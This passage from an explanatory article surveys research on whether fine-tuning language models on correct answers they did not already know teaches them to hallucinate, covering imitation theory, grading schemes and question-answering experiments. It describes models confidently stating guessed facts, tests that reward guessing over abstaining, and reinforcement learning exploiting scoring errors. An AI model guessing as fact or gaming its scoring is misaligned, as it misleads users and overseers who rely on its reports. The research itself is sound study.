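# Fine-tuning language models on highly rated answers that contain facts they do not know

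## Highly rated answers and what the student model already knows

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the stage of training in which a language model learns to respond to requests by copying example answers. It comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to continue text of every kind. Developers usually try to pick example answers that are correct, clear and helpful, but such answers can still contain facts that the model has not learned. Researchers have suspected since at least 2021 that copying these answers teaches a model to state things it does not know, and from 2024 on several groups ran experiments to test this.

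The student is the model that developers fine-tune, and the demonstrator is the person or stronger model that wrote the example answers.

### Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning

A language model takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. In pre-training, developers run the model over a very large collection of text and adjust its parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The model learns facts as a by-product, because a page about a religious movement, for example, is easier to predict if the parameters store the founder's name. The model learns a name well if it appears often enough in the text, but may retain almost nothing of a name that appears only twice.

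This stage produces a base model. It holds a great deal of information, but because it continues text, it does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may well produce a second one, as if completing a quiz sheet.

For SFT, developers collect pairs of a prompt x and a target answer y, where y consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The loss on one pair, the quantity that training pushes down, is

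L(x, y) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the next token of the target, given the prompt and the target's earlier tokens. Each term is zero if the student assigns the correct token a probability of 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Since a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, lowering this loss is the same as raising the probability that the student produces the whole target answer, word for word.

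SFT is a form of behavior cloning, which means learning to act by maximizing the likelihood of a demonstrator's recorded actions. In a driving task, the recording would pair each situation the driver faced with what the driver did. In SFT, the situation is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token.

### How a quality score enters

A model trained to copy bad answers becomes a bad assistant, so developers rate the answers first. A quality score Q(x, y) measures how correct, helpful or well worded the answer y is as a response to the prompt x. The score can come from human raters or from another model trained to predict their ratings.

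Researchers can use the score to choose which pairs to train on. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, start from Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions with answers that an OpenAI model wrote. They rank the pairs using a quality score for half of the ranking, and in their strictest setting fine-tune on the top 5%, about 2,600 pairs.

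The score can also set a weight on each pair, so that training pushes down

Σ w(x, y) · L(x, y)

where the sum runs over all pairs and w(x, y) rises with Q(x, y). A pair with weight 2 counts as though it stood in the data twice. The filter is the special case in which w is 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it.

Imitation learning, in which a system learns a task from recorded performances, offers a close parallel. Suppose fifty drivers supply the recordings, some of them expert and some careless. Plain behavior cloning produces a driver with a mixture of all their habits. If the designer can estimate each driver's skill and gives the skilled drivers' recordings more weight, the clone drives more like the experts. Quality-weighted SFT likewise gives better demonstrations more weight, though the rating usually applies to a single answer rather than to its author. In their plain form, both methods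 weight demonstrations by quality without taking the learner into account.

### Two questions

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, worked with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and with questions that other researchers had generated from the entries of Wikidata, a public database of facts. The task was closed-book question answering: the model gets a question and no documents or search, so the answer has to come out of its parameters. Two of the items were these:

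- "Who founded Science of Mind?" Answer: Ernest Holmes.
- "Where is Benedict located?" Answer: Hubbard County.

Before any fine-tuning, Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the base model could answer each question. They prompted it with four solved questions of the same kind, to show what was wanted, and repeated this with ten different sets of four. Each time they took the model's most probable answer and sixteen random samples. For the Science of Mind question, the most probable answer was Ernest Holmes every time. For the Benedict question, the model never produced Hubbard County in 170 attempts. Its answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. These are the right kind of answer, so the model evidently understood the question but lacked the fact, or at least could not produce it. SliCK, the researchers' method for classifying question-answer pairs from such samples,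 labels this pair Unknown.

A rater who has the reference answers would give both pairs full marks. Both would therefore pass any quality filter for a fine-tuning set and get the same weight in training.

Their losses differ a great deal, however. Suppose for simplicity that each answer is a single token, and that the student gives Ernest Holmes a probability of 0.9 and Hubbard County a probability of 0.001 (the figures are invented). The losses are then about 0.1 and 6.9. Training acts on the raw score from which the model computes a token's probability, p, and the upward push on that score is 1 − p: 0.1 for Holmes and 0.999 for Hubbard County, about ten times as strong. So at equal quality and equal weight, the pair that the student does not know contributes most of the push, at least at the start. Even so, Gekhman and colleagues found that their student took substantially longer to fit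 unknown pairs than known ones.

From the Benedict pair, the student may simply learn where Benedict is, or it may learn to name a definite place whenever someone asks for the location of a town of which it has no record. The same training step is consistent with both. Gekhman and colleagues call it a common conjecture that such training encourages a model to make up answers, and they test it. The Holmes pair doesn't pose this problem, because the student practises stating something it could already produce.

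### True, well written, known to this student

An answer can be true and well written without being known to the student model. The truth of "Hubbard County" depends on geography, and the quality of the writing depends on what readers want from an answer, and here a place name is enough. Whether the answer is known depends on the student. A larger model, or one whose pre-training text had more about rural Minnesota, might name Hubbard County without trouble. For that model, the Benedict pair would be as harmless as the Holmes pair, even though the answer's truth and rating would be the same.

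A quality score Q(x, y) depends only on the prompt x and the answer y, but the measure of knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues use also depends on M, the model under test.

The type of question is also not enough to tell whether the model knows the answer. In one test set, 466 questions had the form "Who founded …?". The base model's most probable answer was right every time for 134 of them, and the model never produced the right answer for 140. It did worse on questions of the form "Where is … located?". Of the 7,646 in the training data, it always got 553 right and never got 3,071 right. All the pairs consist of a clear question and a correct answer, so reading them would not show which facts the model knew.

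Si and colleagues suggest that selecting answers for quality may bring in more material the student never learned, because highly rated answers often come from experts or stronger models and go into advanced detail. This is plausible, since few texts tend to mention the extra detail an expert adds. They also report that choosing pairs only for the student's familiarity with them cut hallucinations significantly but left the model worse at following instructions, so they rank every pair by familiarity and by quality and average the two ranks.

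A longer answer can't be labeled "known" or "unknown" as a whole, because the student model may know only some of its claims. For example, the sentence "Benedict is a small community in Hubbard County, Minnesota" contains at least three atomic claims, meaning single statements that can be checked separately: that Benedict is a small community, that it is in Hubbard County, and that Hubbard County is in Minnesota. A student might know which state the county is in but know nothing about Benedict. A paragraph of biography can contain dozens of such claims but receive a single quality score.

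### Two senses of hallucination

Researchers use "hallucination" for two different things in this field, and their results are easy to misread without the distinction. In the broad sense, a hallucination is a false claim stated as fact. In a narrower sense, which Gekhman and colleagues adopt, it is a failure on a question that the base model could answer before fine-tuning. (A third use, for statements that contradict a document in the prompt, does not arise in closed-book question answering.) The two questions show where the senses part:

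| Response after fine-tuning | Broad sense: false claim stated as fact | Narrow sense: failure on something known before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benedict: "Texas" | Yes | No |
| Science of Mind: a wrong name | Yes | Yes |
| Science of Mind: "I don't know" | No | Yes, on a literal reading |

The last row is an oddity of the definition that matters mainly when developers train a student to abstain, that is, to decline to answer. Such a student can state fewer falsehoods while failing on more questions it used to get right. The row matters little for a student trained only on answers, because that student always answers.

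The narrow sense also covers two cases. The fine-tuned model may still store Holmes's name but produce another, or it may have lost the name. Gekhman and colleagues count both as hallucination and leave telling them apart to later research.

In the broad sense, hallucination remains common, though the figure depends heavily on the test. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions on law, medicine, research and coding over three turns of conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. Outside coding, the rate was the share of atomic claims whose cited source did not exist or did not support them, so a true claim with a bad citation counted as a hallucination.

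The lowest rates are much lower in a newer test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The test revises *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. A model with 60 right answers in 100, 4 wrong ones and 36 refusals would score 10%. A low rate therefore reflects how readily a model declines to answer more than how much it knows.

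Models seem to guess most on questions like the one about Benedict. Fan and colleagues asked models about obscure artworks and little-cited papers, then asked the same questions about invented ones. The models were more likely to decline when the item was invented, and tended to guess when it was real but obscure. The researchers hypothesize that a real but rare item has left some trace in the training text, enough to lead the model to guess.

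These totals don't show how much SFT contributes, because they describe finished models that have gone through pre-training, SFT and usually further training with rewards. A false claim could come from any of these stages or from several together. To isolate SFT's effect, an experimenter has to start from one base model, change only the answers it is fine-tuned on, and compare the results.

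## The theoretical argument that copying a better-informed teacher rewards guessing

The suspicion that SFT teaches guessing rests on a general argument about imitation. A demonstrator often acts on information that the student lacks. The student can't copy how the demonstrator uses that information, so it copies the visible behavior of giving a definite answer.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument about language models in a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023. According to The Decoder, he described a base model as holding a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that turns the graph into answers. For example, one training pair might ask for the genre of Star Wars ("Sci-Fi") and another for the spin-off film about Han Solo ("Solo"). If the graph contains the genre but not the film, the first pair teaches the model to answer from the graph, and the second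 teaches it to answer even when the graph lacks the fact.

As with the Benedict pair, the student might memorize the answer. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, pointed out that this does no harm but achieves little, because developers want good answers to questions outside the training set. If the student generalizes instead, it learns to make things up. Goldberg restricts the argument to questions that the model has to answer from its own knowledge. The argument does not apply to summarizing a supplied text, because the student can see the same text as the demonstrator.

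### What the best imitator does

Write x for the prompt, a for the answer, and z for whatever the demonstrator knows and the student does not. The demonstrator gives answer a with probability p_demo(a | x, z), but the student never sees z. Over many examples, the SFT loss is lowest when the student gives each answer the probability with which it actually occurs, as far as the student can tell the cases apart. That probability is

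p(a | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p_demo(a | x, z)

where p(z | x) is the probability of each value of z given the prompt and what the student already knows. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove this result for agents that learn by imitation and call it policy averaging. They assume that the student can represent any policy that depends only on what it observes.

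One way to sample from this sum is to add it up and draw an answer from the total. Another is to draw a value of z from p(z | x) and then do what the demonstrator would have done on seeing that value. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Shaking the foundations* that the two are equivalent. So a perfect imitator behaves like someone who guesses the missing fact and then acts as if they had looked it up. A real network can produce answers with the same frequencies without going through those two steps internally.

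In the question about Benedict, z is the town's location. Suppose the student gives Texas a probability of 30% and Louisiana 20%, and spreads the rest over other places (the figures are invented). A demonstrator who knows the location states it flatly. The best imitator therefore flatly states Texas 30% of the time and Louisiana 20%. It says "I don't know" only as often as the demonstrator does on questions that look like this one to the student, which may be never.

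Weihs and colleagues describe a game in which this kind of imitation loses points. One of three unlocked doors hides a reward of 2, and each of the other two hides a loss of 2. A fourth door always gives a reward of 1 but needs a code, which the player can learn by trial and error. The expert knows where the reward of 2 is and opens that door. A player without that knowledge should learn the code and take the 1. But the expert never uses the coded door, so an imitator never learns to use it. The imitator picks an unlocked door at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average. The coded door corresponds to "I don't know" because it is the best choice for the ignorant player but is absent from the demonstrations.

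In experiments on a navigation task, Weihs and colleagues also varied how far teacher and student could see. Students learned better policies from teachers whose view was closest to their own, so a better-informed teacher is not always better to copy.

The missing z can also be context, such as a customer's file, rather than a fact about the world. A support agent who has the file open rarely asks the customer for details, so a student that copies the agent without seeing the file will ask too rarely. A difference in skill can have the same effect. A demonstrator who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, so a student that is bad at it learns to use one too rarely.

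### A worked example

Suppose a demonstrator faces 100 questions, answers the 90 it knows and says "I don't know" to the other 10. The student knows the answers to 40 of those 90. It can tell which questions it knows the answers to, but not which of the remaining 60 the demonstrator knew.

On those 60 questions the demonstrator answered 50 times and abstained 10 times. If the student abstains on each with probability q, the part of its loss that depends on q is

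− 10 log q − 50 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 1/6. The best imitator therefore abstains on about 10 of the 60 and guesses on about 50. A more honest student with q = 0.9 would have a loss of about 116 on this part, against 27 for the imitator, so SFT pushes it towards guessing.

A cruder student, which abstains on a random tenth of all questions, does slightly worse. It guesses on 54 questions and abstains on 4 that it could have answered.

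In the reverse case, with the numbers swapped, the demonstrator knows the answers to 40 questions, and the student knows those 40 and 50 more. The demonstrator abstains on 50 of the 90 questions that the student can answer, so the best imitator withholds about 50 answers it knows.

| Student | Known answers given | Guesses | Abstentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows 40, abstains on the rest | 40 | 0 | 60 |
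| Knows 40, imitates a demonstrator who knows 90 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Knows 90, abstains on the rest | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Knows 90, imitates a demonstrator who knows 40 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Withholding a known answer is usually less dangerous than making one up, though it makes the student look less capable than it is. One model can make both errors. Goldberg expected that an open base model trained on answers from OpenAI's GPT models would make up answers when only the GPT model knew the facts, and might abstain on questions that only the base model could answer.

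### How a guess affects the rest of the answer

A language model chooses each token based on the tokens before it, including those it wrote itself. Ortega and colleagues use a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, to show why this causes a further problem. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert, but not told where the prize is, gives each box a probability of 1/2, which is correct at this stage.

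If the model now picks box 1 and predicts what is inside, it predicts a prize with certainty, because box 1 held the prize every time the expert opened it in the records. The correct probability is still 1/2, because the model chose the box at random. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion. The remedy is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention, an event that the hidden fact did not cause and that gives no evidence about it.

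They also simulate a gambler who faces five slot machines, one of which pays out more often than the rest. The gambler imitates a noisy expert who knows which machine is best. When the gambler treated its own past choices as evidence of which machine was best, it kept returning to a wrong machine in two of three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it ended up mostly on the best machine in all three. Three runs of twenty rounds can only illustrate the effect.

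By the same reasoning, a student that has written "Benedict is a small town in Texas" may continue as though an informed writer had written it, adding a Texan county and climate. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the prompt reveals most of what the expert knew, and possibly large when it doesn't. Their training method needs an expert who can say what to do next after the student makes a choice. But SFT data is a fixed set of recorded answers, and Ortega and colleagues describe learning the right behavior from such records alone as an open problem.

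### Calibrated probabilities and expressed doubt

An obvious objection is that the SFT loss penalizes overconfidence. A student that gives Texas a probability of 0.99 incurs a high loss when the target is Hubbard County. The loss is lowest when the student is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the answers it gives a 30% probability are right.

This is correct, and the derivation above depends on it. But the loss calibrates the probabilities of the possible answers, while the user reads only one answer sampled from them. A student can correctly assign 30% to Texas and still write a sentence that expresses no doubt. Its probability of answering "I don't know" can also be calibrated, but that means it matches how often the demonstrator abstains. In the worked example, that probability is 1/6 on questions about which the student knows nothing.

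In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement suggests that the model didn't know, but a user who asked once would have seen only one definite date.

They also prove that calibration can make errors unavoidable in a base model. Consider the task of sorting statements into true and false by checking whether the model gives them a probability above a threshold. In its simplest form, their bound is

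error rate of generated text ≥ 2 · (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible errors, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If δ is also small, a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones has to produce some false ones. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pre-training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This happens without any SFT, even if the text has no errors. A student may therefore already tend to guess before fine-tuning starts.

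Researchers disagree about how much SFT harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that the base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B were better calibrated than a version trained further on preferred and rejected answers. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports noticeable overconfidence on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, after instruction tuning, whichever instruction data the developers had used. The studies use different tests, so their results may both hold. If SFT does harm calibration, real students do worse than the ideal imitator, because even repeated sampling would understate their uncertainty.

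*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) provides more direct evidence that students learn to express less doubt. It studies training in which the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra information. The more information the teacher had, the less uncertainty the student expressed and the shorter its responses became. Its performance in mathematics fell. Other researchers had used a similar method on science questions, tool use and coding, and reported higher accuracy and fewer expressions of doubt. So students pick up a better-informed teacher's confidence, but this doesn't always make them less accurate.

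### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues are best known for a different argument, about how developers score finished answers. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess can't lower the score and might raise it, so the best strategy is never to abstain. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way.

The imitation and grading arguments don't depend on each other. Imitation can teach guessing without any scoring of the student's answers, because the cause is the gap between the student's knowledge and the demonstrator's. A student that already knew every fact in its SFT targets can still learn to guess from grading. The two arguments also predict different amounts of guessing. In the worked example, the imitator guesses on 50 of the 60 questions it can't answer, because the demonstrator abstained on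 the other 10, while a student trained for the highest test score guesses on all 60.

The two can combine when developers select SFT data by quality. Kalai and colleagues note that the scoring guide for WildBench, the one exception among the ten, may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. If a quality filter ranks answers the same way, it may remove the demonstrator's 10 abstentions from the training set. The model that best imitates the remaining answers would guess on all 60 unknown questions, even though every answer in the set is true.

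### The case for reinforcement learning

Schulman and Goldberg both concluded that developers need reinforcement learning (RL), in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the scores they receive. According to The Decoder, Schulman said that behavior cloning can teach a model to express uncertainty or challenge a premise, but not when to do so. The right moment depends on what the student knows, which the person writing the examples usually can't see.

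With RL, the scorer doesn't need to see it either. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. A student that is right with probability p gains on average by answering only if

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 9, the threshold is 90%. A guess that is right one time in ten would score −8 on average, so the student would do better to abstain. Scoring this way requires only the correct answer. Kalai and colleagues propose stating such a confidence threshold in the test question itself.

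Reinforcement learning (RL) works only as well as its scoring. If wrong answers and abstentions earn the same score, RL rewards guessing directly. Schulman warned that human raters reward what sounds right and may lack the information to check a claim. OpenAI's reward models at the time predicted which of two answers was better but gave no useful signal of how much better. RL also tends to exploit errors in the scoring, so the student may pick up faults that it would not have learned through imitation.

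Goldberg notes that if RL starts from an SFT model that never says "I don't know", it has no such answer to reward, so he suggests first training the student to abstain in some cases. The same problem arises in the game with the doors, where a player that has learned to ignore the coded door is very unlikely to find a long code by chance. Developers also often penalize the student during RL for moving away from its SFT version, and a uniform penalty discourages better-calibrated behavior as much as any other change.

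Results so far are mixed. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before RL and worse calibration after. Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, said that post-training had reduced both hallucination and calibration.

Weihs and colleagues combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Their method weights the imitation loss heavily where a helper model that receives only the student's observations can predict the teacher's action, and relies on reward elsewhere. The weight therefore depends on what the student can observe, which a quality score does not take into account.

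### Predictions and limits

If the argument is right, two equally good training sets can have different effects on the same student. Schulman predicted that smaller models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more often, because they hold fewer facts. A student should abstain about as often as its teacher does, regardless of how many facts the student itself lacks. Ortega and colleagues note that the bias remains however much data the student has and however expressive it is, so more examples of the same kind should not help with questions whose answers the student still lacks.

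Goldberg says that the argument "provably holds", but the proof covers only an ideal imitator that can never obtain the hidden information. A language model can store new facts during fine-tuning. Readers of Goldberg's note pointed out that if training changes all the weights, the student may learn that the film is called *Solo*, as it would have in pre-training. The argument then applies only to the student's answers to other questions, and the proof doesn't establish how far a habit learned from one question spreads to others.

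Another reader objected that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper showed less hallucination after SFT than in the base model or after RL. A third replied that the advantage over RL held only for the largest model. The argument is about SFT on known answers versus unknown ones, so this evidence doesn't settle it. SFT could reduce hallucination overall and still reduce it less than it would with better-chosen answers.

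The theory also doesn't predict how large the effect is. The base model that Gekhman and colleagues tested named Texas and Louisiana for Benedict before any fine-tuning, so SFT may add little to a habit formed in pre-training. Only experiments can show why a student would start to fail on the Science of Mind question, which it could answer before, because the argument doesn't explain this.

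## Question-answering experiments that vary the share of unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether training a model on facts it doesn't know makes it fail on questions it could answer before. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on many versions of one dataset, each with 6,142 question-answer pairs. All the answers were correct, but the versions differed in how many of the pairs the base model already knew.

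### Sorting the facts

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a public collection covering 24 relations, or kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a country's capital. The researchers picked 12 relations at random for training. Of the rest, they kept 7 for a separate test and dropped 5 as too similar to the training relations (where someone died may draw on the same knowledge as where they were born). They also removed training pairs that overlapped with the test set, so that a model could not answer test questions correctly by repeating its training answers.

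They then used SliCK to sort the pairs by which of the base model's answers were correct. Its ten prompts give 10 greedy answers (the most probable answer to each prompt) and 160 random samples per question:

| Category | Greedy answers (10) | Sampled answers (160) | Example | Share of data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
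| MaybeKnown | Some correct, but not all | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The researchers report these shares for the data as a whole. By their counts, 25% of the training questions are MaybeKnown and 34% are Unknown. In the main experiment, they group the first three categories as Known. They kept the proportions of the relations the same in every mixture, so a dataset with more Unknown pairs did not also have more questions about, say, birthplaces.

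Each student trained for 50 epochs (passes through its dataset), by which point it reproduced every training answer. After each epoch, the researchers measured its accuracy on a development set, a separate group of questions used to monitor training. Early stopping means keeping the version of the student that does best on this set, which in these experiments came after 5 to 10 epochs.

The experiments measured accuracy on test questions whose answers a fine-tuned model can't learn from its training pairs. It will nearly always fail on the ones the base model didn't know, so a difference in accuracy between two fine-tuned models comes mostly from questions the base model could answer. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable measure of hallucination in the narrow sense of failing on something the model knew before fine-tuning.

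### Slow to learn, harmful once learned

The fine-tuned models learned Unknown pairs more slowly than Known pairs, so at early stopping they had fitted most of the Known pairs but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones, regardless of the proportion of each in the training data.

Students trained on more Unknown pairs were less accurate at every length of training, and the gap widened as training went on. This result alone doesn't show that Unknown pairs do harm, because the dataset size was fixed. Each added Unknown pair replaced a Known one, so the drop in accuracy may have come from training on fewer Known pairs.

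To separate the two explanations, Gekhman and colleagues removed the Unknown pairs from each mixture and trained on the rest. At early stopping, this made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, models trained on the full mixtures did worse than those trained on the filtered ones, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown pairs. Models trained on the filtered mixtures lost very little accuracy between early stopping and 50 epochs, so most of the late decline came from the Unknown pairs.

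The researchers also fitted a linear regression to the results from all the mixtures after every epoch:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the number of Known pairs that the student has fitted, divided by the size of the whole dataset, and U is the same for Unknown pairs. The regression accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86). For a dataset that is half Known and half Unknown, it predicts the following:

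- With only the Known half fitted, K = 0.5 and U = 0, which gives about 40.6%.
- With both halves fitted, K = U = 0.5, which gives 36.4%.

These are the regression's predictions. The measured accuracies for this mixture were 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs. Both predictions are more than two points too low, but the predicted drop of about 4.2 points matches the measured one. The match is partly luck, because the examples the student had fitted by early stopping were not exactly the Known half.

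Training on unknown facts also lowered accuracy on the 7 relations that were absent from training, by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the training relations. The regression for these questions has the same form, with an intercept of 36.2 and coefficients of 3.2 for Known pairs and −3.0 for Unknown pairs (R² = 0.95). A student trained on unknown locations can therefore get worse at naming founders. Gekhman and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the student learns a general behavior of answering without a basis in what it knows. That fits the imitation argument, but a student that was losing stored facts of all kinds might also get worse on new relations.

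### The best-known facts are not the best training data

The researchers also trained students on pairs from a single category, again with 6,142 pairs each. They compared these students with one trained on a natural mixture, which kept the category shares of the original data. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training pairs | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs |
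| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

The accuracy of the student trained only on Unknown pairs fell from 37.5% to 25.8% overall, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on HighlyKnown questions. The test set contains 2,464 HighlyKnown questions, so by the end the student missed about 980 more questions that the base model had answered correctly with every prompt. HighlyKnown questions account for about 9.4 points of the lost overall accuracy and MaybeKnown questions for about 4.2, while small gains on the other two categories offset about 1.9 points. Training on WeaklyKnown pairs also lowered accuracy, though by less, which suggests that the harm doesn't start at a sharp line between known and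 unknown facts.

Training on MaybeKnown pairs gave higher accuracy (43.6%) than training on HighlyKnown pairs (40.5%), even though the model knew the HighlyKnown facts better. Most of the advantage came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was 69.9% after MaybeKnown training and 60.1% after HighlyKnown training. On HighlyKnown questions, the two models were about equally accurate.

One likely reason is that the student already assigns a high probability to the answer in a HighlyKnown pair, so the training signal is weak. With a MaybeKnown pair, the student produces the answer under some prompts but not others, and training can make it more consistent. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches more than style or format, because the choice of facts affects how well a student uses what it learned in pre-training.

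The natural mixture did as well as MaybeKnown pairs at early stopping, although about a third of its pairs were Unknown. By 50 epochs it had dropped 1.7 points, while the drop for MaybeKnown pairs was not statistically significant. In this setting, a developer who stopped training at the right time would have gained almost nothing by removing the Unknown pairs.

### The same answers for famous and obscure subjects

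Unknown pairs may differ from Known pairs in other ways, such as having rarer answers, and this could itself affect the results. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2023) describes an effect it calls Frequency Shock, in which a fine-tuned model overpredicts rare names that appear in its fine-tuning data and underpredicts common names that appear there too few times. Some of the decline on test questions could come from this effect.

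Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, varied the popularity of the subjects in the training questions while keeping the answers the same. They took questions about countries, sports and occupations from PopQA, a collection of questions about famous and obscure subjects, and kept only those whose answer was the most common one for its type (USA, soccer or actor). They split these questions by the popularity of the subject, using Wikipedia data as a stand-in for how often the subject appears in pre-training text. For example, one half includes a question about Vanessa Angel's occupation, and the other includes one about Edwin Wallock's. The answer to both is "actor", but Wallock's popularity score is less than a thousandth of Angel's.

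The test questions had answers other than "actor", so a model that had only learned to say "actor" would fail. Llama 2 7B got 20.1% right without fine-tuning, 44.5% after training on popular subjects, and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. Both kinds of training helped because they taught the model to answer in the right form. The two datasets had the same answers, so the answers can't explain the gap between the two fine-tuned scores.

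The two models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and the gap between them grew as less popular questions were added. In this experiment, training on obscure subjects was the worse choice even for a developer who wants good answers about obscure subjects.

#### Attention to the subject

Ghosal and colleagues explain the gap by attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the model's next prediction. In the question about Wallock, his name points to whatever the model has stored about him. The word "occupation" points to common occupations in general. In a simplified model with one layer, the score for an answer a is

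score(a) = α · s(a) + (1 − α) · r(a)

where α is the attention on the subject, s(a) is the support that the subject gives to a, and r(a) is the support from the type of question. Let d be the lead that the type of question gives to its favorite answer over the correct one. The model then gets the question wrong whenever

α · s(correct) ≤ (1 − α) · d

In an invented example with d = 1, a strongly stored fact (s = 4) fails only once α has dropped to 0.2, while a weaker one (s = 1.5) already fails at 0.4. If fine-tuning lowers the attention on the subject, weakly stored facts fail first, even though the model still stores them.

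The researchers prove that fine-tuning can reduce a model's attention to the subject of a question. Each training step shifts attention towards the token that better predicts the target answer, which is the subject if the fact is well stored and the question type if it is poorly stored. The shift applies to all questions of the same type, so training on obscure actors can make the model pay less attention to the names of famous ones.

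In Llama 2 7B, the model trained on obscure subjects did attend less to the subject, except in the first few layers. This supports the account but does not show that the lower attention caused the errors. The proof also covers only questions of the same type as the training questions, so it can't by itself explain the decline that Gekhman and colleagues found on new relations.

In a simulation with artificial facts, fine-tuning could reduce accuracy even when the facts weren't new to the model. Every fact had appeared in pre-training, and the model could recall all of them in their original form. Fine-tuning on the facts that had appeared most often still gave accuracy about 10 points higher than fine-tuning on the rarest. The gap shrank with more pre-training, presumably because the model then stored even the rare facts well.

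#### Does early stopping remove the harm?

Ghosal and colleagues also compared fine-tuning on the better-known and lesser-known halves of three ordinary question sets. Accuracy was higher with the better-known half, by about 6 points on PopQA, 4 on EntityQuestions and 7 on history questions from MMLU. They tuned early stopping, learning rate and other settings separately for each dataset, so training for too long does not explain the gap.

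This seems to conflict with the finding that Unknown pairs are neutral at early stopping, but the comparisons are mostly different. Gekhman and colleagues found that adding Unknown pairs to Known ones did no harm if training stopped early. Replacing Known pairs with Unknown ones lowered accuracy even then. Training on Unknown pairs alone gave 37.5%, against 43.6% for MaybeKnown pairs. The comparison between halves also involves replacing pairs rather than adding them.

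On the MMLU history questions, however, adding the lesser-known half lowered accuracy despite the tuning. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the better-known half gave 61.4% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for the whole set and 55.6% for the lesser-known half. On PopQA and EntityQuestions, fine-tuning on a random half of the data worked nearly as well as using the better-known half, which suggests that a moderate number of well-known facts can offset the effect of obscure ones.

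### False answers that match the model's own

Facts that a model knows may also be easier in other ways, and this could make them better training data. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, address this by using the same questions with different answers. They worked with multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law, and with four base models: Llama 2 in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B. For each model they built three datasets of equal size:

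- The harmonious set has questions that the base model answered correctly, with the correct answers.
- The incompatible set has questions that it answered wrongly, with the correct answers.
- The self-aligning set has the same questions as the incompatible set, with the base model's own wrong answers.

They gave each answer an explanation, mixed in an equal amount of general instruction data and trained for three epochs. Training on harmonious data gave higher scores than training on incompatible data in every comparison. The average gap was 11.27 points on held-out questions from the same source and 14.58 points on MMLU questions from the same field. For MMLU questions from other fields, they report a gap of 14.57 points in the text, but the sixteen differences in their results table average about 10.2.

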